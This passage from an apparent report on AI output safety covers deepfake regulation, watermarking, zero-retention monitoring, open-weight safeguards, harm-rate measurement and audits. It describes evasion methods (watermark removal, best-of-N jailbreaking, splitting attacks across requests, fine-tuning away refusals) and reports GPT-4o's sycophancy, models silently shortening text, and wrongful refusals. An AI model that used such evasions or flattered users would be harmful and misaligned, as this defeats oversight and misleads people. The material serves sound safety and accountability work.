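Regulators moved quickly. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom opened an investigation into X on 12 January, and the European Commission opened one on 26 January. California's attorney general ordered xAI to stop producing the images. According to Just Security, regulators could act fast because people already agreed that such images are harmful, and only the method of making them was new.

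Some of these authorities were still using laws written for social networks. Minnesota instead banned "nudification" technology itself, so its law can apply to images that nobody posts. A federal judge refused xAI's request to block the ban, finding that the balance of interests heavily favored the state, according to Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'*.

### When a copy appears online

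Removal becomes possible once a user posts an output. In the US, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic fakes. Since 19 May 2026, it has also required platforms to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

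The person depicted, or someone acting for them, must find the image before they can request its removal. The request must identify the image, state in good faith that it was published without consent, and include a signature and contact details. The removal duty applies to services that mainly offer a forum for users' content, so it doesn't cover a picture in somebody's private chat. It is also limited to nudity and sexual conduct, which would exclude many of Grok's bikini pictures, however humiliating they were.

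Platforms' own rules can go further than the law. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* examined 40 popular platforms between April and June 2025 and found that 27 had explicit rules on AI-generated content. The researchers used software to collect 2,518 web pages that mentioned AI, narrowed them to 431 relevant passages, and sorted the rules by hand.

| Approach | Platforms |
|---|---|
| Apply existing content rules to AI-generated posts | 25 |
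| Require, encourage or add AI labels | 18 |
| Give users advice or controls | 17 |
| Limit what the platform's own AI tools make or share | 14 |
| Restrict earning money from AI content | 6 |
| Restrict AI posts that break no other rule | 5 |

Of the 40 platforms, 17 offered their own tools, and the 14 that limit those tools come closest to preventing harm at its source. But the study recorded what platforms promised without checking whether they enforced it, and it finished months before the Grok scandal.

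For *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nude images to X, all of people who did not exist. They reported half as copyright violations and half under X's rule on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks. American copyright law gave X a strong legal reason to act on the copyright reports, and the Take It Down Act now gives it one for intimate images too.

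Hash-matching can block copies of a known image without requiring a new complaint for each one. Through StopNCII, a free service for adults, a person creates a hash of an intimate image on their own device and shares only the hash with participating platforms. The person needs a copy of the image to do this. If someone generates another version, it will probably have a different hash, so the victim has to repeat the process.

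### Tracing a copy to its source

A victim who finds a fake online may want to know which product made it. A provider can help by adding signed origin data or a watermark to its outputs.

Signed origin data is a record attached to a file. Under the C2PA standard, which many technology companies support, the generator records which tool made the picture, adds a hash of the picture, and signs the record with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and if someone alters the picture, the hash no longer matches. But a screenshot has no record, and many platforms discard the data when a user uploads a file. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with origin data to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description.

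A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content itself, so it can survive a screenshot. In images, software makes tiny pixel changes that a detector can recognise. These patterns usually withstand ordinary cropping or compression better than a deliberate attack. Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to watermarked pictures and used another model to reconstruct them. This removed 93% to 99% of the marks made by RivaGAN, a method that had resisted simpler attacks, and left the pictures in good condition.

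Text is harder to mark because it has fewer details to change. In one method, a secret key divides the possible tokens into two halves at every step, and the system slightly favours the "green" half. Ordinary text should be about 50% green. If *g* of *n* tokens are green, the detector calculates how far the text is from that average:

*z* = (*g* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

With 140 green tokens out of 200, *z* is 5.7, and the chance of this in ordinary text is less than one in 100 million. If someone rewrites half of the answer, about 120 green tokens remain and *z* drops to 2.8. Ordinary text would score that high about 0.3% of the time, so a platform that scanned a million posts would get around 3,000 false matches. A single sentence is enough to accuse somebody of a crime, but 14 green tokens in a 20-token sentence would prove almost nothing.

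Even a perfect watermark normally identifies the product, not the user. If the provider has kept a log of outputs, it can look for the matching one, act against the account and refuse further edits of the same photo. Otherwise the victim learns only which company's model made the picture. An abuser who runs an open model on their own computer can turn the watermark off.

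## Plan for outputs that the provider cannot see

A provider that keeps a log can search it for a false accusation or use it to review a mistaken ban. Some products keep no log, and some models run on computers that the provider can't reach. A provider that can see and change less after release has to finish more of the safety work before the model gives its first answer.

### Six kinds of deployment

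An ordinary chatbot keeps each conversation in the user's history and the provider's logs. A temporary chat disappears from the history, but the provider may keep a copy for a while. OpenAI, for example, has kept temporary ChatGPT conversations for up to 30 days for safety.

Under zero data retention, the provider keeps no copy of prompts and outputs. Providers offer this mostly to businesses that build on their models. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to ChatGPT's Free, Plus, Go and Pro plans. The person typing is therefore often a customer of one of these businesses, and the provider can't tell them apart from the business's other users.

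In sealed-hardware processing, the provider runs the model on servers whose memory its own staff can't inspect, as Apple does with Private Cloud Compute. A model can also run inside an app on the user's phone or laptop. A developer can also publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone who downloads them can run the model, alter it and share it.

| Deployment | Refusal | Held output | Monitoring | Bans | Later fixes |
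|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logged chat | Yes | Yes | Full text, over time | Yes | Yes |
| Temporary chat | Yes | Yes | Until the copy expires | Yes, if the user is logged in | Yes |
| Zero data retention | Yes | Yes | One request at a time, plus any saved scores | The business, but often not its individual users | Yes |
| Sealed hardware | Yes | Yes, if the check runs inside | Only the signals that the design lets out | Only if requests are tied to an account | Yes |
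| Model on the user's device | Yes, unless the user alters the model | Yes, unless the user removes the filter | None, unless the app reports back | From updates and online features | If the user installs them |
| Downloadable weights | Until someone trains it away | Only if whoever runs the model adds a check | None | None | Only in new versions |

A provider that cannot see what its users generate can still keep most of its control over the model. With zero retention, it can replace the model or tighten a filter overnight for every customer, though it has less evidence about what needs fixing. With downloadable weights, it may learn of a serious fault from the news and have no way to correct the copies people already have.

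### Checking text without keeping it

The prompt must be in a server's memory while the model works on it, even if nobody stores it afterwards. An output classifier can also check the text there before the server discards it. Refusing requests and holding back output therefore work about as well without a log as with one.

Sealed hardware lets the user verify this. The processor computes a hash of the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key built into the chip. The user's device compares the hash with the one published for the approved program. If they match, the device sends the message encrypted so that only that program can read it. The provider can put a classifier inside the program, and outside experts can check that the program never writes the conversation to disk. But if the provider has to publish the classifier as well, attackers can practise on their own copy.

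A private AI service needs to send its provider very little information for safety purposes. It can block an output without telling the provider. If it reports a count, such as 412 weapons refusals yesterday across all users, the provider can tell whether a filter has suddenly started to misfire. A flag reveals more because it is attached to an account. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers even for zero-retention customers, so it could know that an account set off a classifier 40 times without knowing what anyone had asked.

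OpenAI and Anthropic now offer ways to compare requests without giving their staff access to the text. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed Private Safety Processing in August. The text stays on storage that the customer controls, and automated systems look for patterns across related requests. The customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI learns only its category and severity. OpenAI was also developing a version that stores the text on its own servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds.

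Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, which Anthropic designed with more than 100 businesses. The log can stay in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of the log and sends any flags directly to the customer's staff. This suits a bank whose employee's login has been stolen, because the bank wants to catch the thief. It would work badly if the customer were misusing the model, since the customer would receive the warnings about itself.

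OpenAI can use its signal to decide on enforcement, which works better against dishonest customers. But its staff can't read the text to check whether the software made a mistake, so a hospital that gets a severe alert about biology may have to choose between showing OpenAI confidential records and possibly losing access.

### What "zero" leaves out

Zero retention has exceptions, which a customer should read before promising confidentiality to others. If a classifier detects possible child sexual abuse in an uploaded image, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review whatever the customer's settings. Anthropic's *API and data retention* allows the company to keep the inputs and outputs of a flagged session for up to two years. Both companies also keep data when the law requires it.

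Zero retention isn't available for some models. Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, which now include Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, with an exception for eligible customers who were waiting for the new safeguards. OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for particular models after written notice, and replace it with one of two arrangements. Under the first, OpenAI keeps the text encrypted and staff don't read it unless the law requires them to. Under the second, which is only for severe risks, staff may read whatever the classifiers flag.

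Some features also need storage to work. OpenAI keeps the answer from a background task on disk for about ten minutes, and it keeps a saved conversation until the customer deletes it. It doesn't offer zero retention for saved conversations.

OpenAI makes zero-retention customers responsible for their own users' compliance with its policies. A small company that builds a chatbot for teenagers under these terms may be the only one able to notice that a child is in danger, and nobody can notice if the company keeps no logs either.

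### The case for not looking

Lawyers, doctors and dissidents have good reasons to want no record. Customers told Anthropic that strict rules govern who may see privileged legal material or drug-safety reports, and that only their own staff could review it. In *United States v. Heppner* (2026), a federal judge in New York held that a defendant's exchanges with Claude were not privileged, partly because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to keep and disclose them. Zero retention would weaken that reason, but the fact that Claude is not a lawyer would still count against privilege.

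A dissident may trust the provider and still fear that a government could force it to hand over their conversations. A deletion policy offers limited protection, because a court can suspend it. In May 2025, the court hearing the New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, including temporary ones. The order didn't affect zero-retention customers, whose conversations OpenAI had never stored.

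Stored chats can also leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese AI company DeepSeek. The database held more than a million log entries, some of which contained users' chats.

A company may also fail and sell its users' private chats. Character.AI let people talk to invented characters, including "therapists" and "physicians". It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its platform up for auction. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026) says the sale covered chats from more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. People had written about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and each chat was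 linked to the user's profile and IP address.

Character.AI had told users that it would not sell their personal information. But Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* that the $10 million opening bid came from a company formed the day before Character.AI selected it, and that the agreement put no limits on how the buyer could use the data. Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* that the deal depended on a court order that would move the chats without users' further consent.

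Forty-two attorneys general objected. On 2 December, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) named the same company as the winning bidder, with a bid now over $32 million, and said that the accounts and data of users under 18 would not transfer. The sale still needed the court's approval. Character.AI said it was not selling user data to "a data buyer", because the new owner would run the service and users would keep their chat histories. That distinction is fair, but it would not stop the new owner from using the chats for other purposes later.

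The data for sale also included risk scores for users whom Character.AI had flagged. A provider that saves only safety flags therefore still holds sensitive data that could be sold. An insurer or employer could learn a lot from "suicide risk: high" without seeing the conversation.

A companion app could reduce this risk by deleting its own copy of each chat after 30 days and letting users keep their history on their phones. The company could still notice a crisis that built up over two weeks, and a bankruptcy court could sell only the last month of chats.

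### What goes unseen

Some of the worst misuse looks innocent when each request is viewed alone. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords the same request, often hundreds of times, until one version gets past the safeguards. It also mentions espionage and extortion campaigns that can be seen only by looking across many requests.

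A provider needs much less information to catch someone who keeps retrying a harmful request than someone who splits it into harmless-looking parts. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts and an attacker sends 500 variations. About five get through, but the other 495 set off the filter, so the provider can detect the attacker by counting flags, without storing any text. Someone who splits a cyberattack into 50 ordinary programming questions may never set off the filter. To detect this, a system has to compare the questions themselves.

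There is a real case for keeping text when a model is capable enough to help with a serious attack, but its strength is hard to judge from outside. Anthropic reports "substantial evidence" of attempted misuse, including theft of customers' credentials, but its announcement doesn't include the number of attacks it caught only by comparing stored conversations. Its weaker models remain available with zero retention, which seems sensible because an attacker gains less from them.

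Customer-held storage is probably the best compromise for large organisations. It does little for dissidents or lawyers working alone, who have no security team to receive the flags. Their best options are a sealed service or a model on their own computer, and people planning serious harm can use those too.

### Removing the model instead of the answer

When a developer uploads a model's weights to a site such as Hugging Face, the model becomes hosted content that can be taken down. Anyone can report it, the site can remove it, and its author can object. Removing the model does not affect the text or images that people make with copies they have already downloaded.

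*Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2024) describes an early case. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher and YouTuber, trained a language model on over 130 million posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board. He called it GPT-4chan, let it post more than 30,000 times on the same board, and uploaded it to Hugging Face, which had no content policy that covered it. Three days later, Hugging Face's chief executive offered to leave the model up if Kilcher added disclaimers and switched off the features that let people use it with one click. The staff eventually blocked access completely.

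One user objected that "a model is a tool". Gorwa and Veale agree, but point out that models can also contain content, because a model may reproduce material from its training data. A moderator can watch a reported video and decide whether it breaks the rules, but judging a model means guessing what thousands of people will do with it. Even GPT-4chan could have helped researchers studying hate speech detection. Sites have therefore tried measures short of removal, such as restricting who can download a model or attaching a licence that forbids certain uses. A licence gives the site a reason to act against someone who breaks it, but it can't stop someone whose use nobody monitors.

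Small add-ons are even harder to control. An add-on is a file that changes what a larger model produces, for example by teaching an image generator one person's face. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt found almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, 96% of them women. People had downloaded these variants almost 15 million times, about 430 times each on average. Someone could make a variant with as few as 20 pictures.

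In May 2025, pressure from payment companies led Civitai, a popular site for image models, to ban models of real people. That July, 404 Media reported that users had re-uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Removing a model still helps, since a casual user may not look for it on a second site. Hosting sites should also check uploads against the hashes of models that they or other sites have removed, though determined users will probably evade this check by changing the file slightly.

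### Safeguards that stay in the weights

Anyone with a model's weights can undo its refusals by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on new examples. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) tried to prevent this by simulating these attacks during training and adjusting the model until its safeguards survived them. The safeguards held through hundreds of fine-tuning steps. But in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined this method and another, and found that small changes to the attack could break the protection.

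A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool.

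Filtering whole documents also discards harmless text. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, removed individual tokens instead, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. For the same loss of medical ability, this damaged other abilities less than filtering documents did, and filtering worked better as models got larger. On medical text, their largest filtered models performed like unfiltered models trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation.

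Filters will also mislabel some documents, so *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), by Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, proposes confining what a model learns about a subject to certain parameters, which the developer deletes after training. In a test that removed biology from a small model trained on Wikipedia, an attacker needed seven times as many fine-tuning steps to restore the knowledge as they did when an older method had tried to erase it after training.

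These methods are suited to preventing harms that require rare knowledge, but they do little against harms that need only ordinary abilities, such as writing a cruel message or a false accusation. They also do little when the missing knowledge is easy to supply. For example, 20 photographs can be enough to teach an image model someone's face.

Because nobody can recall the weights, a developer should test the version that an attacker would make, not only the one it plans to publish. Before releasing its open model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI fine-tuned a version to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. That version still performed worse than o3, which OpenAI already offered through its own service. A developer could also offer a new model as a logged service for several months before publishing the weights, to see how people misuse the model while the developer can still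 change it.

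## Measure what gets through and correct it

Private chatbot answers leave no public record, so anyone judging a company's safeguards has to rely on the company's own figures and on outsiders who send test prompts.

### Five measures

Meta and YouTube publish a measure that a chatbot provider could adapt. They have people review a random sample of views, then estimate what share of all views was of content that breaks the rules. Meta calls this prevalence. YouTube's estimate for the last quarter of 2020 was 0.16% to 0.18%, or up to 1,800 views per million. A private answer has roughly one view, so the closest equivalent is the number of harmful outputs per million outputs displayed. The table defines this and four other measures.

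| Measure | Calculation | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs displayed | Harmful outputs that reached a screen, per million outputs | One user with 500 harmful answers counts the same as 500 users with one each |
| Length of exposure | Characters or seconds between the start of the harmful text and its removal from the screen | It looks short if the provider leaves out answers that the check never caught |
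| Wrongful refusals | Refusals of harmless requests, per million harmless requests | It misses vague answers that leave something out without refusing |
| Time from flag to action | Hours from the first flag to a decision, for the median case and the slowest 5% | It looks short if the provider leaves out cases still in the queue |
| Contested decisions reversed | Reversals as a share of the contests decided | It excludes everyone who never complained |

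An answer that an asynchronous filter hides after two seconds still counts as displayed. The provider should also report the first figure separately for each kind of harm, because otherwise a rude joke counts as much as instructions for making a nerve agent.

A low reversal rate can mean that the provider makes few mistakes or that its reviewers rarely admit them. To find out which, the provider could have new reviewers judge a random sample of refusals, including those nobody contested. If they find that 300 of 1,000 were wrong, and the service refuses 100,000 requests a day, then it makes about 30,000 mistaken refusals a day.

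### Why counting flags misleads

The number of flagged answers depends on both how many harmful answers the model writes and what share of them the filter catches. Suppose a service's model writes 1,000 harmful answers in June and its filter flags 900 of them. In July the model writes 2,000, but users have learned to evade the filter, which again flags 900. The monthly report shows no change, although the number of harmful answers that got through has risen from 100 to 1,100.

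Published totals can also count the same thing more than once. OpenAI may send several child-safety reports about one user or file, and its total includes supplements to earlier reports. A rise in the total could mean more abuse, better detection or more follow-up reports.

To estimate what the filter missed, the provider has to look at conversations that it did not flag. Suppose a service displays 10 million answers a day, and reviewers read a random 30,000 of them and find three that are harmful. That suggests 100 per million, or 1,000 a day. If the filter correctly stopped another 9,000 that day, its miss rate is about 10%:

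1,000 / (1,000 + 9,000) = 10%

The estimate is rough because it is based on only three cases. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 200 to 2,900 harmful answers a day, which puts the miss rate between 2% and 25%.

If reviewers wrongly mark one harmless answer in 1,000 as harmful, they will add about 30 false cases to the three real ones. At least one other person should therefore check every answer a reviewer marks as harmful.

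This work is feasible, since one reviewer reading 200 answers a day would finish 30,000 in 150 working days. Privacy is the harder objection, because reviewers would read the chats of people who did nothing suspicious. Asking for volunteers would respect their privacy, but people who misuse the service would probably not volunteer. A provider can remove names before review and tell users that it takes such samples. With zero data retention, a stronger classifier could check a random one in 1,000 answers before the server discards them, and save only the number it flags.

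### What a clean test proves

Suppose instead that the reviewers find no harmful answers at all. The true rate may still be above zero. If each answer has a probability *p* of being harmful, the chance that *n* independent random answers are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so

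*p* ≈ 3/*n*

Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials with no failures. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the provider needs about 47,000 trials to support the same claim. A service with 10 million answers a day could still display nearly 1,000 harmful ones daily. Showing that the rate is below 1 in a million takes 3 million trials with no failures.

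Reviewers can find more of the filter's misses by concentrating on answers where misses are likely. Suppose 100,000 of the day's unflagged answers scored just below the filter's threshold. Reviewers read 10,000 of these and find 80 harmful, which suggests about 800 in the whole group. They also read 20,000 of the other 9.9 million and find none harmful. By the 3/*n* rule, those 9.9 million could still include almost 1,500 harmful answers, so the provider can't assume that low-scoring answers are safe.

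The trials also have to be independent. A company that runs 300 prompts 100 times each has 30,000 results, but if the model tends to respond to a prompt the same way every time, those results are worth little more than 300 independent trials. The bound is then closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

More importantly, the bound applies only to requests like those in the sample, and an attacker chooses different ones. Suppose one wording in a million always gets past the filter. A random test of 30,000 prompts has only a 3% chance of including it. An attacker who finds that wording succeeds every time and can post it online, after which it is no longer rare. If the provider blocks it, the attacker looks for another. A better measure of protection against attackers is how many hours or attempts skilled testers need to get past the filter. The provider has to repeat this test whenever the model or the filter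 changes.

### An audit that repeats itself

Outsiders can't sample real conversations, but they can send the same prompts repeatedly and see whether the answers change. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) built a system called AI Watchman to do this. They took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages, used one fixed version of each page and translated them all into Chinese.

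Every two weeks, the system prompted GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek's chatbot to repeat each page, and recorded refusals. DeepSeek received the pages in both languages. Wikipedia articles are mostly neutral in tone and free to copy, so the researchers expected few refusals unless the subject itself triggered them.

Between July and September 2025, GPT-5 refused 1.2% of the pages and GPT-4.1 refused 3.9%. DeepSeek refused 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. On topics sensitive in China, DeepSeek refused about 31% in either language, compared with 0.4% for GPT-5. The company behind the model mattered much more than the language, although DeepSeek's refusals concentrated on different subjects in each language.

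The repeated tests also detected unannounced changes. In the second half of August, GPT-4.1's refusals of pages about Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, while GPT-5's did not increase. In early September, GPT-5 went from refusing no pages about abortion to refusing 20%, though the increase came from just two pages. GPT-4.1's refusals of abortion pages rose soon afterwards.

Dai and colleagues checked that last change by running some pages 100 more times. GPT-4.1 refused "History of abortion" all 100 times and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in earlier rounds. A page with a 75% chance of refusal would be unlikely to go several rounds without one, so the model had probably changed. The researchers noted that Texas was debating a bill on abortion pills that week, but could only speculate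 about a connection.

The overall refusal rates are less informative than changes in them. About 70% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the page's length as the reason, yet the model repeated more than 380 longer pages. Users also rarely ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia. The rates also exclude answers in which the model altered or shortened the text without saying so, which Dai and colleagues found newer models doing more often. A company could therefore look more permissive in this audit by replacing open refusals with silent omissions.

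### Testing whether an alert arrives

The Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the advocacy group Common Sense Media, tested the same prompts on the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch of ChatGPT for Teens, and treated the comparison as a natural experiment. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than one in four of the crisis referrals that testers thought it should have made. Test accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version, even when the tester claimed to be 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it.

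The institute also tested parental alerts on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent. *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026) describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and talked for 15 minutes about cutting herself. Other chats about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder lasted up to an hour. None of the new accounts triggered an alert; only accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics did.

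The ratio in Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) isn't a miss rate, because an alert may depend on a whole conversation, and many of the 450 prompts could belong to the same conversation.

A dozen accounts is a small sample, but showing that a safeguard fails takes far fewer trials than showing that it works. If each account had a 50% chance of triggering an alert, a test of 12 accounts would produce no alerts only about once in 4,000 tries.

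That calculation assumes that the accounts failed independently, which OpenAI's reply calls into question. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), the company thinks most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active. If so, all the silent accounts would have failed for the same reason. Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI, so it has little reason to be unfair to the company, but alarming results also bring a watchdog attention.

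The dispute would be easy to settle if OpenAI published how long activation takes and the testers repeated the chats on accounts that had been linked for a day, a week and a month. Until then, parents should assume that they may not get alerts from a newly linked account. Even if OpenAI is right, a parent who links an account because they are worried about tonight needs to know that the alerts haven't started.

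Some outsiders now have better access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot in which Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce evaluate the company's safeguards and monitoring from the inside. If OpenAI let such assessors draw their own random sample of unflagged conversations, they could estimate what its filters miss, which testers without inside access cannot do.

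### What would make OpenAI's report checkable

OpenAI has promised to publish a Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering July to December 2026, with a new edition every six months. According to Rijo, it will explain how the company detects and responds to violence and other threats, and include anonymised examples, policy changes and "relevant data". Rijo points out that OpenAI's promise of "meaningful findings" leaves the company to decide what is meaningful.

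A report is checkable only if an outsider could discover that it was wrong. At a minimum, this one should contain:

- harmful outputs displayed per million, for each kind of harm, with the size of the sample, the confidence interval and the definitions the reviewers used
- the share of reviewed answers on which reviewers disagreed
- referrals by country and kind of threat, and what OpenAI later learned about each outcome, including the people who turned out to be harmless
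- the numbers of chats ended, accounts paused or banned and parents alerted, with appeals and reversals
- how often age prediction mistakes adults for teenagers, and teenagers for adults
- the date of every major change to the models or rules.

The dates matter especially in the first edition because most of its six months came before 30 October, when OpenAI announced its limits on violent content. An average for the whole period would hide the effect of those limits. According to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI began in July to alert parents when it closes a teenager's account over violence, so the report could cover nearly all of the first six months of alerts.

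OpenAI should also commit to its definitions before it sees the results and keep them in later editions. Otherwise it could halve its count of harmful answers by narrowing what "harmful" means. Publishing totals would give attackers little help, but publishing exact filter thresholds might help them more.

Someone outside the company would still have to check the labels, and a small check isn't enough. Suppose an auditor rereads 1,000 of the answers that reviewers had marked harmless and finds no mistakes. By the 3/*n* rule, up to 0.3% of those labels could be wrong, or about 90 in a sample of 30,000. If the company had reported only three harmful answers, the true number could be about 30 times as high. The auditor should reread the whole sample, or at least the answers that a separate model flags as doubtful.

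### Correcting without a recall

A chatbot provider that finds a fault can usually change only what users receive next. It has little ability to recall earlier outputs the way a carmaker recalls cars with faulty brakes.

| Correction | Typical time | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Add a block rule | Hours to days | Stops only what the filter recognises, and some harmless answers too |
| Retrain the model | Weeks | May change behaviour that was fine |
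| Notify affected users | Days, if there is a log | Requires a search of private chats |
| Return to an earlier version | About a day | Loses the new version's improvements |

These corrections work best together. If a model starts recommending a dangerous dose of a common medicine, the provider can block answers about that medicine the same day, retrain the model over the next few weeks and then remove the block. In the meantime, it can search its log for the mistake and warn everyone who received it, though a warning is pointless when the user wanted the harmful answer. The warning should appear inside the user's account, because a family member might see an email or a notification on a locked phone.

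The best-known withdrawal of a model version followed an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, encouraged their anger and endorsed impulsive decisions. Two days later, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. The next day, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

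The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test specifically for sycophancy and relied on the good results, which it later admitted was the wrong decision. OpenAI also thought that a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that limited flattery. Counting flags would have helped little, because flattery broke no content rule.

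OpenAI rolled back the update quickly because it still had a working earlier version, and every provider should keep one ready. But about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and restoring the old model did not help someone who had already quit a job on the newer one's advice. OpenAI explained the mistake in public posts, which that person may never have read.

A provider also has to check that its correction worked, and random sampling is a slow way to do it. Suppose a new rule halves the rate of harmful answers from 100 to 50 per million. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, reviewers would need to read about 470,000 answers from before the change and as many from after it. Replaying the prompts that led to known failures on both versions and comparing the results takes much less work. This can't reveal new failures, though, so the provider still needs to keep sampling.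 After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would also have needed to add a test for flattery, because reviewers who look only for violence and self-harm will pass a model that praises users' bad ideas.
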